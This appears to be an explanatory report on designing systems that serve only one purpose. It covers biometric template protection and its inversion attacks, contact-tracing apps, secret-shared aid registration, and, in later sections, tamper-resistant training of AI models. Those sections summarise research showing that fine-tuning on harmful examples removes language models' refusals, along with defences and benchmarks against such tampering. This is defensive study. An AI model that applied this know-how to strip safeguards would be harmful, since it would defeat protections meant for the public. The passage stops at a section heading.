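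The evaluation used three collections of faces: 337 people in a controlled setting, 70 people on phone video and 197 drivers on near-infrared video from inside a car. Two recognition models produced the embeddings. The attacker knew the scheme, everyone's keys and the statistical distribution of the embeddings under attack, though a real attacker would not know that distribution. An inversion counted as successful if a system that stored unprotected embeddings would accept the recovered embedding as the right person.

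With random keys, the attack inverted 68.5 to 100% of templates at the 0.1% false match threshold, depending on the collection, the model and the overlap. At an overlap of two, the setting recommended in 2021, it inverted at least 95%. At a stricter threshold of 0.01%, the range was 10.5 to 99.6%. The attacker's unrealistic knowledge probably inflates these figures somewhat, but it does not explain why this attack did better than the old one, which assumed the same knowledge.

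### Keys chosen to resist the attack

The team responded by testing every key before using it. Their algorithm generates a random key, protects the person's embedding with it and then attacks the result. If the attack succeeds, the algorithm discards the key and tries another. To allow a wide margin, it rejects a key even if the recovered embedding would pass as the person only in a system that accepts one stranger in five.

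The table gives the results at the 0.1% threshold. Each range covers both recognition models and all three collections.

| Overlap | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | False non-matches, random keys | False non-matches, selected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5–96.3% | 0–3.4% | 0.3–3.3% | 5.9–20.3% |
| 1 | 93.5–98.6% | 0–2.0% | 0.1–2.1% | 3.6–13.1% |
| 2 | 95.6–98.9% | 0.1–3.7% | 0.1–1.3% | 2.2–12.2% |
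| 3 | 97.9–100% | 0.4–4.4% | 0.1–1.1% | 0.9–8.5% |

Selected keys reduced inversion to between 0 and 4.4%, but the system failed to recognise people more often. The increase in failures was smallest at an overlap of three, which the team now recommends. Even then, the system failed to recognise up to one person in twelve, which could mean that someone collecting food is turned away. The algorithm also took between 12 and 30 minutes to find a key for each person, although an operator could prepare keys in advance. At an overlap of four, it could not find a suitable key for everyone.

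The accuracy also depended on the range of values in the embeddings, which earlier studies had missed. One of the two recognition models produces embeddings with a wider range, and raising those values to high powers exaggerated the differences between photographs of the same person. With random keys, the system failed to recognise people in 8 to 53% of comparisons until the team rescaled the embeddings. Rescaling was easy, but an operator who combined the scheme with an untested model might not have noticed the problem until the system began refusing people.

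The low inversion rates are harder to interpret than the high ones because the same attack was used to select the keys and to test them, with only the starting guesses changed. The results therefore show that these keys withstand this attack, but they are much weaker evidence that the keys would withstand a new one. The 2021 attack was also the "worst case", meaning the strongest found so far, and the team later found a stronger one.

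An agency that learns of a better attack can choose new keys and enrol people again, which helps if nobody has copied the old templates. A successor who already has the old templates can keep them and wait for attacks to improve.

### What the unlinkability score leaves out

PolyProtect's designers also wanted templates made with different keys to be unlinkable. They measured this with the method in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues, 2023). An evaluator makes several templates of each person, typically ten, each with a different key, and compares all the pairs, whether they come from the same person or two different people. For each comparison result, the evaluator calculates how much more likely it is to come from one person than from two. Averaging this over the same-person pairs gives a score from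 0 (fully unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable).

Unprotected embeddings scored 0.76 in the Ethiopian test. PolyProtect scored about 0.2 in the May 2026 experiments, and selecting the keys made little difference. Scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.21 with random keys and from 0.19 to 0.26 with selected ones.

A score of 0.2 is an average and doesn't mean that an attacker can link 20% of people. It can hide a minority of pairs that are very easy to link. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel found such a minority in 2021. Their overall scores with random keys were between 0.09 and 0.16, but when two templates were extremely similar or extremely dissimilar, they almost certainly belonged to one person. Choosing keys to avoid these extremes brought the scores down to 0.04 or less.

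The score also depends on how the evaluator compares the templates. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues call two templates linkable to some degree if "there exists some method" of telling that they probably came from one person, but an evaluator can test only the methods available. The PolyProtect studies compared the protected templates directly. An attacker who knows both keys could instead invert both templates and compare the recovered embeddings. The May results suggest this would often work against random keys, although the team did not try it. The score does not cover the operator's ordinary comparison of a photograph with a stored template.

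It also doesn't cover the personal traits that Kaushik and colleagues inferred from PolyProtected templates. On the Chicago Face Database, which contains 597 people in four ethnic groups, their classifiers picked the right group 90 to 92% of the time, compared with 92% for unprotected embeddings. Accuracy was lower in another experiment in the same paper, at 58 to 67%, but always guessing the largest group would have been right only 33% of the time.

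### Why duplicate detection needs linkable templates

The Idiap group wanted an aid agency to find duplicate registrations by comparing stored templates, without exposing anyone's face. Unlinkability prevents this. When Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues used a new key for every registration, about 90% of repeat registrations went unmatched. In October 2026, they proposed using one random key for everyone. With that shared key, the protected templates revealed duplicates about as well as unprotected embeddings did.

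PolyProtect could also find duplicates without a shared key. While a newcomer is still in front of the camera, the system could transform the new embedding with each enrolled person's key and compare the result with that person's template. Stragapede and colleagues tested a search of this kind, and the right person came first 94 to 97% of the time, compared with 98% without protection. They searched only for people who were already enrolled, so the test didn't measure how often the system would mistake a newcomer for someone already enrolled. The advantage of a shared key is that the agency can look for duplicates later, using only the stored templates.

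With a shared key, PolyProtect loses unlinkability within a programme. A thief with only the templates can compare them to see which belong to the same person, which would rarely have worked when each registration had its own key. Unlinkability between programmes may remain, because if a food programme and a clinic use different keys, their templates should still not match directly. The October experiments did not test this.

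Even then, a government that took over both programmes might gain more than twice as much information as it would from one. In the 2021 study, inversion was generally easier with several templates of one embedding, each made with a different key. When the overlap was three, even the weaker attack succeeded about 90% of the time with four or five templates. That experiment favoured the attacker because all the templates came from exactly the same embedding, whereas two programmes would normally take separate photographs. Neither 2026 paper reports a similar test with selected keys.

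A shared key also makes it hard to replace one person's template after a leak. If the agency gives that person a new key, it can no longer check them for duplicates. If it changes the key for everyone, it has to photograph everyone again, unless it kept the unprotected embeddings that the scheme was meant to let it discard.

### How well do shared keys resist inversion?

One bad shared key would expose everyone in the system, so the choice of key matters more than before. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues repeated the inversion attack using the same three collections and two recognition models, with an overlap of three. With random shared keys, the attack inverted 91.3 to 100% of templates at the 0.1% threshold. The researchers then took keys the selection algorithm chose for individual people and applied each one to everybody. With these keys, the attack inverted between 0.5 and 3.4% of templates.

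They also tried choosing keys without using any faces, so that an agency could choose its key before enrolling anyone. The attack inverted only 0.1 to 1.1% of templates when the algorithm had tested the keys on lists of random numbers, and 2.1 to 10.1% when the keys were assembled from parts of successful keys. As in May, this was the same attack that had guided the selection of the keys.

The successful keys gave a small coefficient to the number with an exponent of 1 and a large coefficient to the number that PolyProtect squares. This probably helps because squaring hides whether a number was positive or negative (0.2 and −0.2 have the same square). In the invented example, the term with an exponent of 1 contributed the most, so the algorithm would probably have rejected that key.

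Selected shared keys were slightly less accurate than selected personal keys, because a personal key also helps tell people apart. In a search for duplicates, a false non-match lets someone register twice, while a false match puts an innocent person under suspicion. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more real duplicates. The team has not yet designed the full duplicate check and describes better accuracy as the next step.

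### A setting the operator could change

PolyProtect uses the same formula whether people have their own keys or share one. The operator decides how to assign the keys, and could therefore change the scheme's unlinkability. An enrolled person could not tell from the scheme's name or its published unlinkability scores whether they had their own key or shared one.

In this case there was a legitimate reason for the change, because aid is limited and people who collect two rations leave less for everyone else. The researchers also explained the conflict openly and tested irreversibility again before recommending the change. A successor could make the same change to track people, and would not have to publish anything.

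An operator can use a shared key for new enrolments, but converting existing templates to that key is harder because it requires the original embeddings, new photographs or a successful inversion. Inversion would usually work if the old keys were random, but the known attacks would nearly always fail if the keys were well chosen. Well-chosen keys would therefore be a real obstacle for a successor who has only the templates and keys, but a much smaller one for a successor who also has a passport database to match against the templates.

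## Can a system be designed to serve only one purpose?

PolyProtect can do little to stop its operator from repurposing the system, because the operator holds both the templates and the keys. Two other designs leave the operator with much less to misuse. Decentralised contact tracing, which more than 40 apps used during the COVID-19 pandemic, kept the record of who had met whom off the central server. Janus, a registration system that researchers designed with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), splits each person's biometric template between two offices so that neither can search the collection alone.

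### Contact tracing without a central list

A contact-tracing app warns people who have spent time near someone who later tests positive. The best-known decentralised design is DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing), which Troncoso and other researchers published in spring 2020. Troncoso and Lueks give its purpose as "notify contacts of index cases", where an index case is a person who has tested positive. They contrast this with "perform contact tracing", which sounds similar but could include working out who infected whom, monitoring the people warned and enforcing their quarantine. An app that did all this might need names, phone numbers and locations.

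In DP-3T, each phone generates a secret random number, the seed, and replaces it every day with a hash of itself:

*SK(t+1) = H(SK(t))*

The phone uses each day's seed to calculate a set of short-lived identifiers, which look random to anyone who doesn't have the seed. If each identifier lasts 15 minutes, the phone needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 a day. It broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order. Nearby phones store each identifier they receive, along with the signal strength and the date.

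When someone tests positive, the health authority authorises their phone to upload the seed from the first day they were probably infectious. A central server publishes it. Every other phone downloads the seed, hashes it to get the seeds for the following days, regenerates the identifiers and looks for them in its own list. If the matches show long enough contact at close enough range, the phone warns its owner, and no record of the warning leaves the phone. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the published seed reveals nothing about earlier days. After the upload, the patient's phone picks a new seed so nobody can predict its later identifiers.

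The server's operator therefore has a list of random numbers that it has already published. The list contains no names or places and doesn't show how many people a patient met. A police force or new government that took over the server would find little that it couldn't have downloaded as an ordinary user. The operator also can't use the system to confine chosen people to their homes. To trigger a false warning, someone would have to transmit an identifier near the target and then get the server to accept a false upload, which would be difficult on a large scale.

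The contact data still exist, but on people's phones. Police who seized one phone would find a list of random numbers, and they would generally need the seed from the other person's phone to put a name to any of them. Troncoso helped design DP-3T, so the favourable assessment in her chapter with Lueks is not independent. But the protocol is public, so anyone can check what it sends to the server.

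### Leaks and the role of Apple and Google

The system still leaks some information. Only people who test positive upload a seed, so an internet provider that notices the upload can infer that the customer is infected. Apps can send dummy uploads so that a real one doesn't prove infection. The server also receives the phone's internet address. Some countries ran their servers on commercial clouds, where firewalls and load balancers can keep logs that the app's designers don't control. Protecting those addresses depended on a logging policy, a kind of promise that the rest of the design doesn't rely on.

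Publishing a seed also lets anyone recognise all the identifiers that the patient's phone broadcast on a given day. Someone with Bluetooth receivers across a city could then work out where the patient had been. People who never test positive don't face this risk, because their identifiers keep changing and nobody publishes their seeds. The DP-3T team had a version that prevented this tracking, but phones would have had to download more data. Troncoso and Lueks acknowledge this as a practical compromise.

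DP-3T also needed help from Apple and Google, because their operating systems restrict what an app can do with Bluetooth in the background. The two companies built a very similar framework into their phones, but used a new random key each day instead of the hashed seed. Apps based on this framework were downloaded at least 90 million times.

The companies then decided which apps could use the framework and what information those apps received. In its first version, apps got only a summary of each exposure, and workarounds delayed some countries' warnings by up to eight hours. Owners of some older iPhones had to wait six months for support. A health ministry could not collect the underlying contact records just by rewriting its app, which made repurposing harder. But the arrangement also moved some of the trust from governments to two companies that can change the operating system with an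 update. Most users had no way to check what either company was doing.

### The extensions people wanted

Once the apps existed, people suggested using them for epidemiological monitoring, enforcing quarantine and collecting data on those who had received warnings. According to Troncoso and Lueks, nobody implemented these ideas. After researchers found in the second half of 2020 that the virus also spreads through the air in badly ventilated rooms, many countries added a way to check in at indoor venues. People immediately suggested using check-ins to help enforce limits on customer numbers in bars and restaurants.

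The rejected extensions would have needed information that the server didn't have. Enforcing quarantine, for example, requires knowing whether someone is at home. A government could still have released a new version that collected this information, but people would have had to install it, and it couldn't have recorded anything that happened before they did.

Researchers found evidence in at least three countries that the apps worked despite their limited purpose. People warned by the apps went on to test positive about as often as those found by human tracers, and warnings reached contacts outside the household faster. But the privacy protections made it hard for health authorities to gather statistics quickly and show the public that the apps were worth using.

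### Luca and TraceTogether

Other countries built systems that gave the authorities more information. Germany's Luca app recorded visits to venues so that health authorities could get the names and phone numbers of people who had been in the same place as an infectious person. Troncoso and Lueks report that German police obtained visitors' details from the system despite some protections. Luca's purpose was fairly narrow, but it required identifiable records, which the police could request. A leak from a comparable Australian system revealed the locations of defence sites and domestic violence shelters.

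Singapore's TraceTogether resembled DP-3T more closely. It used Bluetooth, didn't collect locations, and stored encrypted records of encounters on the phone, deleting them after 25 days. The main difference was that a central server generated the identifiers and could connect them to registered users. An infected person uploaded the identifiers that their phone had received, and the server worked out whom they had met. Balakrishnan (2021) explained in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* that once the government deleted a user's registration details, data that their device had exchanged with others "cannot be decrypted any longer". Until then, encryption on the phone didn't protect the data from whoever controlled the server.

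Singapore had a public health reason for this choice. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020), Balakrishnan told CNN that human tracers needed to know "how, when and where, and from whom" an infection had come. He argued that they could find carriers without symptoms only by following detailed chains of transmission. DP-3T can't reconstruct those chains because its designers deliberately kept the necessary data off the server.

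In June 2020, the South China Morning Post quoted Balakrishnan's assurance that TraceTogether data were "only used for contact tracing". On 4 January 2021, a minister of state for home affairs told parliament that the police could obtain "any data", including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day, Balakrishnan said that the police did this by ordering people to hand over their phone or their token, a small device that the government gave to people who didn't use the app. By then, 78% of residents had joined the programme, and the police had used its data in a murder investigation.

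On 8 January, the government acknowledged its error and promised a law in a statement from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). The ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) describes a bill that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The bill overrode any other law that gave officials wider access, and an official who misused the data could face two years in prison. The government later shut the programme down and, by 1 February 2024, had deleted all the personal data except the data from the murder case. The police are keeping that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence, according to the ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and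 SafeEntry* (2024).

The police used the data in a way the minister had ruled out, and nobody had to alter the software for them to do so. Many people would still think a murder investigation a good reason to use such data, and the government did largely keep its promise to delete the data. The same order to hand over a phone would have been much less useful against DP-3T, because no central server could have turned the random numbers into names.

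### Janus: a yes or a no

Contact tracing can leave data out of the system because phones can do the matching themselves, but an aid agency looking for duplicate registrations has to keep some data on everyone it enrolls. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks et al., 2024) proposes a way for the agency to find duplicates without holding a readable biometric database. Each check reveals only whether the person registering is already in the database, without identifying the matching record.

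Two parties run the system. The registration station, typically a local branch, scans the newcomer's fingers, eyes or face. The biometric provider, which could be the ICRC's headquarters in Geneva, holds the other part of the data. The version with the strongest protection uses secret sharing, which splits the templates between the two parties so that neither share reveals anything by itself.

Suppose a template is 1011. The station picks four random bits, say 0110, as its own share. It calculates the provider's share with the XOR operation, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The result is 1101, because

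*1011 = 0110 XOR 1101*

The station then deletes the template and the provider's share. Someone who steals 0110 learns nothing about the template, however much computing power they have, because every four-bit template is still possible. For example, the template would be 0000 if the missing share were 0110, and 1111 if it were 1001.

To check a newcomer, the two computers use secure multiparty computation, a way of calculating a joint result without showing each other their inputs. They combine the shares only inside this calculation, which measures the distance between the newcomer's template and each stored one, compares the distances with a threshold and gives the station a yes or a no. If the answer is no, the station can enrol the newcomer.

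The parties also refresh their shares from time to time, so that a thief can't combine a share stolen this year with one stolen next year. Each party XORs its share with the same random number and deletes the old version. If the random number is 0101, the shares above become 0011 and 1000, which still combine to give 1011. A thief with the station's old share and the provider's new one would get 0110 XOR 1000 = 1110 instead of 1011.

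Each check needs the provider's cooperation. If an armed group seizes a station, the provider can stop answering. *JANUS* (Koltermann, 2024) reports that the system then gives out no further information. Whoever controls the station can't remove this safeguard, so it is stronger than a query limit on the operator's own server.

Until the provider notices, though, the group could put people in front of the scanner and learn whether they had registered. Lueks notes that this alone can be dangerous, citing Afghanistan after the American withdrawal. A hijacked station could also keep copies of new arrivals' biometrics, because it briefly handles each new template in readable form. The designers assume that both parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the data they see.

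### How fast and accurate is it?

The designers built three versions. The first uses only multiparty computation, as described above. The second is a hybrid in which the station stores encrypted templates and the provider has the key. The station calculates the distances using homomorphic encryption, and the two parties then use multiparty computation to compare them with the threshold. The third keeps the templates in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the station's processor that answers only requests the provider has signed. The provider signs them without seeing the biometrics.

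The table gives the time and communication needed to check one newcomer, using a single core of a laptop processor.

| Version | People enrolled | Biometrics | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation | 1,000 | two irises | 39 seconds | 0.93 GiB |
| Multiparty computation | 1,000 | four fingerprints | 52 seconds | 2.36 GiB |
| Hybrid | 8,000 | two irises | 40 seconds | 56 MiB |
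| Hybrid | 8,000 | four fingerprints | 4.4 seconds | 155 MiB |
| Trusted execution environment | 8,000 | not separated | under 0.05 seconds | under 1 KiB |

The fastest version depends on the chip remaining secure. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware, so the designers don't claim that this version is safe in the long term. They recommend the hybrid for large programmes and multiparty computation alone for small ones.

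Accuracy was harder to achieve than speed, because each newcomer has to avoid matching everyone already enrolled. If the false match rate of one comparison is *m* and *N* people are enrolled, the chance of at least one false match is

*1 − (1 − m)^N*

With *m* at 0.01%, which is good for a single scan, and 10,000 people enrolled, 63% of honest newcomers would be wrongly flagged as cheats. Janus therefore takes several scans and reports a match only if all of them match. Four fingers with a false match rate of 1% each have a combined rate of 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Two irises at 0.01% each have the same combined rate. With 10,000 people enrolled, Janus would then wrongly stop about one newcomer in 10,000.

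A duplicate now goes undetected if any scan fails to match. If each finger fails 1% of the time, the system could miss up to 4% of duplicates. The designers accept this because turning away someone entitled to aid is worse than occasionally helping someone twice. They tested the speed with random data and calculated the error rates assuming independent errors, so neither figure comes from a trial on real people. Requiring every scan to match also conflicts with the aim of collecting little data, because avoiding false accusations means taking more biometrics from each person.

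### Will the two parties stay separate?

If the station and the provider pool their shares, they can reconstruct every template. They could also leave the templates split and agree to run a different calculation, such as one that identifies the person in front of the scanner. Multiparty computation can calculate almost any function its participants choose. In this version, the mathematics lets either party block new uses, so the system keeps to one purpose as long as one of them is willing to do so.

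The designers think the ICRC can meet this condition. Its headquarters, delegations and local branches are usually in different places and have their own computer systems, and its legal privileges protect it from subpoenas. The split looks strong against a militia that captures one branch, but it is weaker against the organisation's own leadership if one person can give orders to both offices. It would be weaker still if a government gave the two roles to two of its departments, because both would answer to the same ministers and courts.

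A later design divides control between separate organisations. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) is meant to help aid agencies find people registered with more than one of them, and proposes that the headquarters of two different agencies hold the shares. It compares details that agencies already record, such as names and birth dates, instead of biometrics. In a test with about 131,000 synthetic records, the system missed 0.57% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098% of new registrations. At the researchers' target size, a full comparison took three hours, 84 times faster than an existing method.

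Rausch and colleagues state that no such system can stop a field team controlled by an attacker from submitting one invented registration after another to find out who is on the other agencies' lists. Only a limit on queries would slow this down. xDup also reveals more than Janus when it finds a match, because the field team learns which agency holds the matching record, and staff from both agencies then compare the full files.

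Janus appears never to have been deployed. The ICRC planned to have its biometrics project with Switzerland's federal institutes of technology fully under way by February 2021. In October 2024, according to Koltermann, Lueks could still only "imagine developing a prototype" that combined Janus with an earlier system for handing out aid. In 2025, ICRC staff tested PolyProtect with Stragapede and colleagues, which suggests that the organisation hadn't settled on Janus. Speed may no longer be the main obstacle, since Bloemen, Kales and colleagues (2024) proposed ways to match irises under multiparty computation more than 1,000 times faster than Janus, with Red Cross aid among the intended uses. The evidence for Janus therefore comes from proofs and laboratory measurements, unlike the evidence for decentralised contact tracing, which millions of people have used.

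### Would the same methods work for an AI model?

The main strengths of these designs are a narrow purpose, little or no readable data held centrally, and control divided between parties. Some of these strengths carry over better than others to an AI system whose abilities are in its weights.

Some models can realistically be limited to a narrow purpose. A hospital could use a small network that only detects fractures in X-rays, and a later director would struggle to make it do much else without retraining it. A face recognition network is easier to repurpose because the police can use its matches as easily as a border agency can, and so is a general model because it is built for flexibility.

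Keeping data out of central hands also works well for the system around the model. If the hospital deletes each X-ray after the diagnosis and keeps no log of queries, a successor has no archive to search. Leaving an ability out of the model may not be as durable. Nobody can later reconstruct the encounters of 2020 if they went unrecorded, but someone who holds a model's weights may be able to add a missing skill by fine-tuning it on new examples. Leaving the skill out protects against repurposing only while the examples, the expertise or the computing power are hard to get.

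Two organisations could in principle divide control of a model by each holding a share of the weights and running it together. Computing time would be a serious obstacle. Janus took 39 seconds to compare one pair of irises with those of 1,000 people, and a large language model does far more arithmetic than that to produce a single word. The developer would also normally have had the complete weights in one place during training, and anyone with a surviving copy could run the model without anyone else's cooperation. A captured Janus station, by contrast, has only random-looking halves of templates once Geneva stops answering.

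## Can a restriction be trained into a model's weights?

Filters, query logs and access controls are separate from an AI model's weights, so a successor who holds the weights can run the model without them. A lasting restriction has to be in the weights. The developer would have to train the model to do its permitted job well and other jobs badly, and to stay that way when somebody trains it further. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem in image recognition, mostly to protect companies' investment in their models, and in language models, mostly to stop people getting help with dangerous or criminal projects.

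### Training a model to fail outside its domain

A company sells a smart camera with a face recognition model on board. A buyer gets at the model and retrains it to make deepfakes. Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, use this case to explain non-transferable learning, which aims to make such retraining pointless. The developer divides the world into a source domain, the data on which the model may work, and a target domain, the data on which it must fail. Training then minimises

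*L = L_source + R_target*

Training minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the model's error on permitted data, as in ordinary training. The second is a penalty that grows as the model gets better at the forbidden data. In its simplest form, the penalty is the negative of the model's error on forbidden data, multiplied by a number that reflects how much the developer values failure on that data. Minimizing the sum therefore lowers the error on permitted data and raises it on forbidden data. Ding and colleagues cap the second term because the model could otherwise keep lowering the sum by getting ever worse at forbidden data while neglecting permitted data.

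Sometimes the developer knows the forbidden domain in advance and has examples of it. In the harder version, the developer has only permitted data and wants the model to fail on everything else. Purpose limitation needs this harder version, because nobody can list every use a later operator might think of. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) describes how developers approximate it by blurring or restyling the permitted images, or generating imitations of them, and using the results as examples of forbidden data.

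A model can only learn to fail on data that look different from the permitted data. A photograph from a departure gate and one from a street protest differ in lighting and angle, so a model could in principle learn to recognise faces in the first and not in the second. But if a border force passes its gate matches to the police, the model has processed only permitted images. A purpose includes what people do with the output, and the loss function has no term for that, so training can at most restrict a model to a domain, meaning a kind of input.

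### How the restricted image models held up

Hong and colleagues surveyed the field and built a benchmark to compare five published methods under 15 attacks. Before applying any attack, they tested the methods on nine sets of images. All five generally lowered accuracy on forbidden images, but on the more complex sets some also ruined performance on the permitted task. On one of these sets, a method called CUPI-domain cut accuracy on permitted images from 45.6% to 0.8%.

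The attacks were tested on one pair of simple image collections, with ten kinds of object to recognise, and the attacker was given a tenth of the training data. An ordinary model trained on the permitted collection recognised 65.7% of the forbidden images. The table shows the restricted models' results under the most successful attack of each type.

| Method | Forbidden images, before attack | Forbidden images, after fine-tuning on them | Permitted images, after the same fine-tuning | Forbidden images, after fine-tuning on permitted images only |
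|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 44.3% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 15.9% | 13.3% | 61.0% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 53.3% | 84.7% | 63.7% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 72.9% | 68.0% | 60.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 58.4% | 51.9% | 60.6% |

No method fully resisted fine-tuning on the forbidden images. SOPHON, which was designed to withstand this attack, ended with the highest accuracy on the forbidden task of the five methods. CUTI-domain came closest to resisting it, since the attack mostly wrecked the model and left it little better than guessing at either task. But CUTI-domain failed badly against an attacker who had only permitted images to train on. This second attack lowered accuracy on the permitted task by at most four percentage points. Training on forbidden images without labels also raised accuracy on the forbidden task to between 42 and 64%, depending on the method.

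A successor would probably have more than a tenth of the data, so these figures don't overstate what one could do, but they come from small networks and a single pair of collections. Hong and colleagues also point out that many of the original papers include no test of whether their restriction survives further training on the forbidden domain.

Ding and colleagues did test this, with a method outside the benchmark. It deletes the connections in the network that matter mainly to the forbidden task and blurs the differences between the categories the attacker would want to tell apart. They also proposed a stricter measure of success than accuracy after an attack, since anyone with enough data can train an accurate model from scratch. They compared an attacker who starts from the restricted model with one who starts from random weights, across many amounts of data. The score is positive if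 the restricted model gave the attacker a head start and negative if it was a handicap. Their method averaged −0.54. If other researchers confirmed that result against new attacks, stealing the model would be no better than building one, which is the most that any restriction on weights can achieve.

### Hardening a language model

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text, and a later round of training teaches it to refuse certain requests. These refusals are easy to remove. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which finetuning on ten harmful examples was enough. A tamper-resistant model would keep its refusals, or any other restriction the developer chose, even when someone with the weights tried to remove them.

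Many defences rehearse the attack during training. The same 2026 paper proposes one called PATCHER, which alternates between two stages. In the first, the developer's own software fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples and records how far the weights moved. In the second, it trains the real model to keep giving safe answers even with that movement added. The loss for the second stage is

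*L_defence = α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)*

*θ* is the model's current weights, *δ* is the change in those weights caused by the simulated attack, and *L* is the error on safe answers. The first term covers the model after the attack, the second covers the model as released, and *α* sets the balance between them. Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER reuses each *δ* for several rounds of defence.

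In the main experiment, on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, attackers fine-tuned the defended model on three collections of harmful examples. It then answered 16 to 71% of harmful test requests, depending on the collection and the test, while a model with ordinary safety training answered 25 to 76%. The defence helped most where it reduced the rate from 56 to 18%, and least where it reduced it from 76 to 71%. TAR, an earlier defence built on the same idea, did worse than ordinary safety training in every test.

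The paper's mathematics helps explain why rehearsal has limits. The defender wants to move the weights in the direction that would make the model safest after a real attack, but can only estimate that direction from a simulated one. For small training steps, and for a simulation no longer than the real attack, the relative error in the estimate is at most roughly

*η · [A · T_real + B · (T_real − T_simulated)]*

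where *η* is the size of a step, *T* counts the steps in each attack, and *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the model and the data. A longer simulation shrinks the second part. Nothing the defender does to the simulation shrinks the first, and the attacker chooses *T_real*. This is only a ceiling on the error, so a defence could do better than it suggests, but the guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer.

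Other developers let an attacker remove the restriction but try to make the resulting model less useful. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else, in the hope that undoing this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. CTRAP simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to respond to ordinary conversation with an error message after such a step.

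Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, takes a less visible approach in which the altered model still writes fluently but makes critical mistakes. In tests on eight models, 51 to 90% of the answers to harmful requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. An attacker who asked repeatedly could still recover a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts on one model, and considerably more on some others. Russinovich mainly tested attackers who had no other source of correct information.

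Hidden errors are more appropriate in a model's answer to a request for a weapons recipe than in a public service. If a ministry retrained a hospital's triage model to decide benefit claims, and the model began producing plausible but false assessments, the ministry might not notice and claimants would suffer. A restriction against repurposing ought to make the system fail openly, so that the new operator knows it doesn't work.

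### What happened when other researchers attacked

Developers of these defences usually test them against an attack they have chosen themselves. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 downloadable language models against nine kinds of tampering, including retraining for a new task with no harmful intent. Five of the models were defended versions released by the defences' own developers. For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a model that complies with every request is of little use if it has lost its ability to reason.

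Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly a model answered requests it should refuse. Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among the defended versions, TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR version's general knowledge score had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because it no longer answered in the required format.

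The team then applied seven defences to three models. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and still allowed harmfulness of 0.70 or more. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as the small ones. However, most of the evidence comes from models of eight billion weights or fewer, and Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that rely on refusal.

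Some of the defences, including one called Booster, had been designed for weaker attacks, so the team also tried a much shorter attack in which few of the training examples were harmful. With its settings tuned for this attack, Booster cut harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, however, every version of the two defences the team tuned ended at 0.82 or higher.

In *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues think this is a general weakness. They sorted 15 defences into two strategies. Anchoring defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, while self-destruction defences let it learn but damage its other abilities in the process. Each relies on limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a maximum change to the weights or a short simulated attack. Once attackers have the weights, nothing forces them to stay within those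 assumptions.

To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models and kept training. The harmful examples and the method stayed the same throughout each run, so any failure would come from persistence rather than a cleverer attack. Three variations of the attack gave 72 runs on defended models, and in every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale, with individual increases between 0.022 and 0.520. On Llama-3.1, the strongest variation left all six defended versions between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 with no defence.

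Zloczower and colleagues describe the defences as mostly delaying the attack, and the delay was often slight. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, after about as much training as the undefended model needed. In one case, a defended Llama-2 model became both more harmful and better at general questions.

The one exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model at 0.069 or below throughout every run. But the defended model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general questions compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. On another model, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but the attacker was left with a model that had lost almost half its general ability. An operator might accept a loss of general ability in a model used for a narrow task, but a company selling a general assistant would not.

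The study has gaps that its authors acknowledge. They ran each combination once, with one collection of 9,000 harmful examples, and used the same 600 general questions to choose some of the defences' settings and to measure capability. They made only three passes through the examples, so nobody knows whether VAA would have held on Zephyr for ten. They also didn't test any defence that removes harmful information from the model's internal representations.

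### Can a model be safe because it never learned?

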